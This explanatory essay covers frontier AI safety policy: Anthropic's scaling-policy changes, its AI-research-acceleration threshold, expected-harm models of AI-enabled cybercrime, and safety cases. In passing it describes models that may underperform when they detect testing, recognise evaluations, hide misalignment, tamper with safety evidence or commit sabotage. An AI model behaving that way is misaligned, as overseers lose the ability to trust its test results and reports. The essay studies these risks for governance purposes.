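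The old policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were in principle conditional, but add that many people took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The clause is therefore a better answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word than to the charge that it let people believe something untrue.

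Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to support it. They never thought a pause was likely, and they compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other models already make possible, was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

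Williams and Freund still see drawbacks. Because a pause would have been costly for a leading company, it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment won't have that effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without publishing more in return. Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

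### Doubling the rate of progress

The most demanding threshold left in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company includes it because faster research could bring on every other danger on its list before anyone is ready for them.

A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in progress would also meet it. For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and at least twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to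 speed up progress further.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times.

Twice that rate is not 18 times, because growth compounds. Two ordinary years give

9 × 9 = 81 times,

so a company that has doubled its rate of progress achieves 81-fold growth in one year. Growth of 18 times would be only ln 18 / ln 9 = 1.3 times the ordinary rate. At the doubled rate, models would pass through the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy in about five months, less than the six months that its second policy allowed between tests.

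Doubling progress also takes much more than doubling the output of researchers, a distinction that Anthropic spelled out in April 2026 after readers found the original wording unclear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Suppose compute still only triples each year. To reach 81, methods must then become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, and since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, researchers have to fit three years' worth of improvements into one. They also need compute to try out their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally:

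rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If AI doesn't affect the supply of compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for discovery speeding up by only two to three times, which takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes more labour. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times the labour in total, with a wide margin either way. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

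This may be the easiest of the three main dangers to turn into a common threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They believe a minimum built this way would already cover the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use.

### The threshold is met

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section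 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also carried out a broader study, for which staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores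 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed. The result also depends on which models the analyst counts. Including models from every developer lowered METR's figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR had stronger evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers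 go faster. So this threshold also has a zone of ambiguity, even though its drafters gave it a number.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, in an amended filing for its public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the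 earlier one concerns a single model, while the later one concerns where the company's research is heading. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, had already concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the line.

The rule includes expectations because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, when the best time to prepare has passed. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked past scores. Anthropic didn't say in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material it redacted from METR's study included forecasts for future models. A company's forecast is more believable when it goes against the company's commercial interest than when it clears the company, but it isn't obvious that this one went against Anthropic's interest, since investors may welcome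 a claim that research is about to speed up.

Crossing the line did not oblige Anthropic to pause. At this threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious research on security, keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats. It also plans to assess its models' behaviour systematically, submit its risk reports to outside review, and become better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this last goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole, including protection of model weights against most state hackers.

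The declaration fits Anthropic's complaint that the old policy discouraged honesty, since the company announced that the threshold had been crossed once the announcement no longer threatened to stop its work. It fits the critics' complaint equally well, because by then the threshold required much less. That month, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

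## The view that limits should be derived from expected harm

Supporters of the expected-harm view want companies to start from expected harm when deciding how high to set a capability threshold. Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million.

### From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

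Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk model to turn a tolerable level of harm into a capability threshold. The model describes how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Analysts use it to find the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit, and to identify safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate $50 million a year in extra telephone fraud from any one AI system. Analysts estimate that a system able to imitate a relative's voice in conversation would add $400 million if anyone could use it, and $30 million if its developer checked customers' identities. The ability to imitate a voice convincingly becomes the capability threshold, and identity checks become the required safeguard. The developer can then test each new system for this ability without having to estimate fraud losses every time.

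Koessler and colleagues thought that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the system or society may have improved its defences.

A limit on harm also needs a scope. If a regulator allows $1 billion of harm a year from all cyberattacks and later sets separate limits for ten kinds of attack, those limits must average $100 million to keep the total the same. A twelve-month period suits company planning but is too short to cover a weapons project that takes several years. The regulator must also decide which effects count, and might include crimes that people commit with the system's help but exclude the losses of workers whom the system displaces.

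For a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Koessler and colleagues leave open what the increase should be measured against, and the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose two companies release equally capable systems in the same week, and together these add $10 billion a year to fraud losses. If each company measures its own system against a world that already has the other's, both can report an increase close to zero.

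### Arguments for and against

A limit on expected harm doesn't restrict a harmless system just because it took a lot of compute to train or did well on a chemistry test. Expected harm also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. If another $10 million would prevent $200 million of expected losses from cyberattacks but only $20 million from fraud, the company can see that it should spend the money on preventing cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison. A limit also obliges the company to act on the estimate and to decide what is acceptable before it sees the result.

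Developers could also choose their own safeguards. Regulators wouldn't have to write today's filters into law, and a company that found a cheaper way to prevent the same harm could use it.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the harm reliably, and companies gain from low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, bringing in outside assessors, or having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack. Critics also compare AI companies to power companies, which nobody expects to foresee everything their customers will do. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain effects, such as single-event disasters in which no other developer stands between the frontier company and the harm.

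Expected harm is an average, so it can also hide the rare disasters that people fear most. A certain loss of $1 billion a year and a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster have the same expected harm, though most governments would work much harder to avoid the second. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for harms that are larger or harder to reverse, and a regulator can set a separate permitted probability for each size of loss. Even separate limits may be too simple, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that one danger may involve a set of interacting scenarios, and that it is unclear how to express them usefully in one measure or in several.

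Koessler and colleagues advise that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might then have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission more outside tests, instead of stopping automatically. It could even keep a capability threshold that looks too lax under its risk model, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate, this discretion is almost unlimited unless someone else decides when the company may use it.

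### How analysts calculate the harm

For each kind of attack, analysts multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They do this once for a world with the AI system and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm that the system adds:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀),

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, with 1 marking the world with the system and 0 the world without it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. If the system leads to 1,200 attempts, of which 12% succeed, the harm is $144 million, so the system adds $44 million.

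The last step adjusts for how widely the developer releases the system. Analysts multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when any paying customer can use the system over the internet. If restricted access cuts exposure to 5% of that level, the added harm falls from $44 million to $2.2 million.

When an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If three easy steps each work 90% of the time and a hard one works 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 7.3% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). An AI system that makes the easy steps certain to work raises this only to 10%, while one that makes the hard step work 50% of the time raises it to 36%. A high score on a test of the easy steps is therefore weak evidence of danger.

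Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed this approach at the research organisation SaferAI. They want analysts to be able to say with 90% confidence, for instance, that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a system scores above a certain level on a test. Events can contradict such a statement, which is part of its appeal. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't move, they know something in their risk model is wrong. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), observes that researchers have often developed risk scenarios and numerical estimates separately.

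### An estimate for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divided this sum among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attacks would follow if Anthropic gave the public access to the model, and how many would succeed.

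| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
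| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the first row, Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals make 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI and that the model adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the added attempts succeed, there are 1.92 million more victims, who lose $10,000 each. The 60% success rate for attacks on large firms comes from a newer evaluation, in which the model completed the simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 runs instead of 3.

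Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law. To get down to it, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to

1 / 67.9 = 1.5%

of what it would be with public access. They estimate that ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of added harm. Access for checked customers only would leave $0.32 billion, and use inside the company almost none. If Anthropic published the model's weights, they assume that the harm would double to $135.8 billion, since anyone could then copy the model and strip out its protections. They conclude that public access is above the acceptable range even with filters. Restricting access to checked customers might be enough, but only if independent audits confirm that the checks work that well.

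### Which numbers are guesses

Most of the inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They took the $500 billion from a published estimate and the 6 out of 10 from a test, but chose the rest themselves, including the number of extra attempts and all the exposure factors. They worked backwards from the $500 billion to divide it among the ten kinds of attack, so the large share assigned to phishing and other common crimes is an assumption. They also left out the simulations that SaferAI's method uses to carry uncertainty through to the total.

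The total hardly depends on the test result. About 73% of it comes from the four common crimes at the top of the table, and Anterola and colleagues didn't take the success rates for those crimes from the simulated attack. If the model had failed all ten runs, they would still put the added harm at $49.9 billion, fifty times the benchmark. Multiplying the chances of the individual steps gives a success rate against large firms of 8.4% instead of 60%, a gap they call an open question. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

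Anterola and colleagues also assume, in effect, that criminals who were already active get no better, and this assumption matters more. The general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the table counts only the extra attempts. If the higher success rates in the first six rows also applied to existing attempts, phishing alone would add $16 billion (80 million attempts × 2 percentage points × $10,000). The six rows together would add about $96 billion, raising the total to roughly $164 billion. The total could also be too low if software that attacks without human help makes the number of attacks depend on computing power instead of the number of criminals.

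Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, which they say would add more than $1 billion a year in harm whatever the true baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, the bottom of the published range, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. This check changes only the baseline, but the other guesses would have to be far too high for the claim to fail, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the central baseline of $500 billion. To add less than that, the model would have to increase phishing by about 0.3% instead of 20%, and the other attacks in proportion.

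The low benchmark makes the claim robust but less useful. Many ordinary tools that help people write emails or code could plausibly raise cybercrime by 0.2%, and nobody could detect such a change in a total that might be $100 billion or $1 trillion. To tell dangerous models from merely useful ones, a regulator would need a higher limit, or one that took account of benefits.

### What defenders gain

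The $67.9 billion is gross harm and doesn't subtract the help AI gives defenders. A model that finds security flaws can help a company fix them, and AI may be especially good at blocking phishing and common malware. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues reduced the added harm from the four common crimes by 25%, 50% and 75%. The total fell to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Removing that harm entirely would still leave about $18 billion, almost all from attacks on large firms.

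That range is still one-sided because it leaves out the existing crime that defensive AI would prevent. If defensive AI cut the existing $500 billion in losses by 14%, it would save $70 billion and cancel all the added harm. Nobody has shown a reduction that large, and attackers may benefit sooner than defenders, who have to install their fixes. But if an estimate leaves out this possibility, a regulator can't tell from it whether releasing the model would raise or lower the world's losses.

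### A billion dollars a year or a billion at once

California's law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The $67.9 billion is a year's losses from millions of incidents, most of which cost thousands of dollars each. A model could therefore add $67.9 billion in losses a year without ever contributing to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only as a reference point.

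Their inputs can give a rough answer to the legal question. The average success costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten categories, attacks on critical infrastructure and the compromise of a whole nation's systems. For these two, multiplying the extra attempts by their chance of success gives 0.0026 extra successes a year, or about one every 380 years. That is 0.26% a year, slightly above the 0.2 percentage points that the invented company at the start promised not to exceed. Anterola and colleagues chose small inputs for these two categories because they assumed the model wouldn't much help elite hackers. These inputs barely affect the annual total, so nobody had much reason to get them right, but a limit on single disasters would depend on them almost entirely.

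### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues could not fill in the formula for biological weapons, where they measured harm in deaths instead of dollars. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number per year is effectively zero, and nobody has observed their success rate or death toll. If an analyst overestimates phishing, breach reports will eventually expose the mistake, but there is no record of attacks to correct an estimate for biology.

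Existing tests can't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that is still hard enough for the newest models, is accepted by several companies and covers the whole process from plan to attack.

Uplift trials come closest to measuring expected harm, but their results are inconsistent. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and published without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested. An earlier RAND trial found no significant difference between the attack plans that teams made with AI and those made with only the internet.

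Multiplying the steps together adds to the uncertainty. Some steps depend on information, which language models supply well, while others depend on materials and practised laboratory skill. As long as the practical steps remain hard, even a large gain in knowledge may not raise the chance of success much. Anterola and colleagues regard this protection as temporary, because better design software and automated laboratories could lower the practical barriers too. They say a future limit would need specialists' estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, with the uncertainty stated.

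Some researchers have made conditional estimates anyway. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti, who asked how much a given trial result would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Such estimates show what a test result would imply if the other assumptions behind them were right, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

### Asking experts for the numbers

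Anterola and colleagues regard their guesses as placeholders for estimates from panels of experts. SaferAI had already sought such estimates for cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. The researchers asked them to consider a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm and imagine an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The specialists were to estimate how many criminals would then attack, how often, with what success and at what cost to the victim.

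For each number, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them. One scenario required 50 such judgments from each expert.

SaferAI combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies them to get a year's expected loss. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution that shows both the experts' average expectation and their uncertainty.

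Asking people for thousands of numbers takes months, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five specialists. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses above the level without AI, with the largest proportional rise in simple phishing. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a better chance of success or greater damage in others.

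Expected losses fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware against large firms. This is only weak evidence that AI makes state hackers less effective. The simulated specialists did mention that AI tools might cause friction, but they also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. Narrower ranges exclude the rare, enormous losses that had pulled up the average, so the average can drop even if the estimated damage from a typical attack does not.

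Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated specialists with humans on the one scenario that had human answers. The simulated specialists' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

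The humans weren't obviously right. One gave a figure that was a third of the organisers' baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer however difficult the tasks the AI could solve. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers. They see more value in showing experts where they disagree, and the study does this well. The experts disagree mostly about how many people will attack and how much damage the attackers will do, and no test of an AI system measures either.

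Estimates tied to test scores also become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues tied many of their estimates to Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles of which Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy to be informative.

### Networks of causes

SaferAI builds a separate risk model for each type of attack. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed representing the wider system, including defences, as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items leading into it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or a wave of incidents, analysts update one part and recalculate the rest.

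A small invented network shows why defences belong in the calculation. Suppose a spam filter lets through half of all phishing emails. Of the people who receive one, 20% click if it is personalised and 5% if it isn't. When 20% of the emails are personalised, the share that gets a click is

0.5 × (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%) = 4%.

If AI lets criminals personalise 80% of their emails, the share rises to 8.5%. But if AI also improves the filter, so that it lets through only 20%, the share falls to 3.4%, lower than at the start. A test of how well the model writes phishing emails would have detected only the first change.

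Jackson and colleagues used phishing as a case study but chose not to propose a threshold. In this kind of network, an item that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders constantly react to each other.

Simpler risk models avoid the long lists of probabilities by treating their inputs as independent, but this assumption is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts. Wrongly assuming independence can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose an attack has two steps, and that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so treating the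 steps as independent gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41%, because most attackers who get through the first step are skilled. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related in this way.

The European Union's code of practice already calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. They also expect added harm to become harder to calculate, because the calculation subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and fewer attacks will happen without it as criminals build it into their routine work. Researchers may then have to rely on uplift trials instead.

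## The view that developers should argue for safety instead of meeting a fixed number

Limits on expected harm need figures that nobody has for the worst dangers, and capability limits need tests that stay informative as models improve. Some people therefore think it is too early to set fixed numbers. They want a developer to explain, with evidence, why its model is safe enough for a particular use, and an independent reviewer to be able to reject the explanation.

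This view puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a fixed threshold, a model passes unless it fails a listed test, so a danger that nobody wrote a test for doesn't count against it. If the developer has to argue that the model is safe, a reviewer can point to the missing test and send the argument back.

Anthropic moved towards this view in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests named in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous ability. It explained that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that it also can't yet specify in detail which safeguards will be needed.

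### Speed limits and reasonable care

Lawyers call this a choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required.

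A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, which makes it the cheaper choice when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a regulator spends $10 million on research to set a numerical limit for AI models, and then $10,000 to check each model against it. Announcing a standard costs only $1 million, but judging each developer's argument costs $500,000. In millions of dollars, the rule is cheaper for n models if

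10 + 0.01n < 1 + 0.5n,

which is true from the 19th model onwards. If the tests become outdated and the regulator has to repeat the research every year, while it announces the standard only once, it needs 21 models a year for the rule to stay cheaper. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a standard may well be cheaper for them. A rule would probably suit the far more numerous firms that build products on those models.

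A rule is fairer when people need to know beforehand what the law requires, or have reason to fear that a judge will favour some of them. It also helps startups that can't afford to hire lawyers to interpret the word "reasonable". A standard is fairer when circumstances differ in ways that matter. A speed limit, for example, penalises a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road but not a reckless one doing 50 in fog. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and said staff had used the extra days to improve the tests. This broke the rule, though a judge applying a standard of reasonable care might have approved.

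Standards can also become rules over time. After courts have decided enough cases about driving in fog, drivers know roughly how slowly to go. Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become more specific in the same way, but no court or regulator is yet deciding cases that would make them so.

### Building a safety case

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power already write arguments of this kind, called safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Candid writers also list their doubts about the case.

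The invented company with the 100 practice networks might write a case for selling its model only to customers whose identity it has checked:

- Claim: a criminal who applies for access is very unlikely to carry out an attack with the model.
- Argument: the criminal would have to pass the identity check and then escape the company's monitoring.
- Evidence: outside testers sent 200 applications under false names, and 4 succeeded (2%). In a separate trial, the monitoring missed 5 of 50 simulated attacks (10%). The chance of getting past both is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%.
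- Doubt: a criminal can apply more than once.

The doubt is serious because a criminal who applies 50 times has a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5% chance of getting past both barriers at least once, if each attempt is independent. The company would have passed if it had only needed an identity check with an error rate below 5%. A reviewer who reads the argument can reject it until the company can block repeat applications. The reviewer might also ask about thieves who avoid both barriers by copying the model's weights.

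Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft designers work from a specification, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and the case remains largely valid until somebody changes the design. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A business that relies on another company's model may not know when the supplier has updated it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising a safety case as test results and user reports come in.

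Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a full-scale example. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. The third is that it is "very unlikely" that Anthropic has failed to notice severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

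The conclusion is thus stronger than any of its four supports. This reasoning can be sound, but only if the supports don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, a model that passes both has about a 0.4% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the other, the chance is about 2.2%, five times as high. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several supports at once.

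Anthropic's seventh claim is that it has considered the right threats, which no test of a model can establish. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse AI.

### How safe is safe enough?

A reviewer who accepts every step of a safety case still has to know how much risk is too much. Suppose an agency that pays welfare benefits wants to use an AI system to assess claims. In tests, the system's error rate is 0.18. The agency's limit is 0.25, so the developer concludes in its safety case that the system is acceptable. However good the tests are, they don't show why the limit should be 0.25 instead of 0.15, which the system would have exceeded.

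The agency might answer that its human officials have an error rate of 0.25. That comparison shows that the system is no worse than the officials, but perhaps nobody ever established that the officials were good enough. Lee and colleagues note that such comparisons are common for AI and that the human or automated baseline was often never formally certified. The agency could instead work out how much harm errors cause, or borrow the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Either way, the limit depends on a value judgment that can't be derived from the test results.

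*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a conventional process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the results with them. A developer that sets its criteria after analysing the risk can choose ones that the results already meet. Safety cases therefore need thresholds too, but they allow the threshold to differ between uses and let the developer choose what evidence to offer.

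### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach any of four thresholds.

| When a model could | The developer should argue that |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model |
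| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Attackers, even well-funded ones, won't become significantly more likely to cause one |
| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | It won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Neither the strongest states nor the company's own insiders will gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

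The arguments get harder to make further down the table. An early argument that a model won't commit sabotage can be simple, because the developer may only need to show that the model isn't capable enough to do it. By the last threshold, AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety case. Anthropic wants developers at that point to consider whether their models have tampered with the evidence. It also wants protection against insiders to cover everyone up to the chief executive.

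Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" or "substantially". If a model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%, one developer could call the change insignificant, another could refuse to release the model, and both could claim to follow the recommendation. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, the policy's main feature is flexibility, as Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

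Anthropic argues for the safety of its own models in regular risk reports. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In it, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

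Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead. It also promises that if all its competitors can make strong safety arguments for their most capable models, it will match them and delay until it does. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

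### Marginal risk

A company racing careless competitors can argue that its model adds little to a danger they have already created. The argument is strong if anyone can already download a competitor's model that gives criminals the same help, because withholding another one would achieve little. It is weaker if the competitor's model runs only on the competitor's own computers, because the competitor could still add filters or withdraw it.

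Some safety policies have allowed for this argument. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's second policy had a similar clause. The danger is that when one company relaxes its safeguards, others will use that as a reason to relax theirs.

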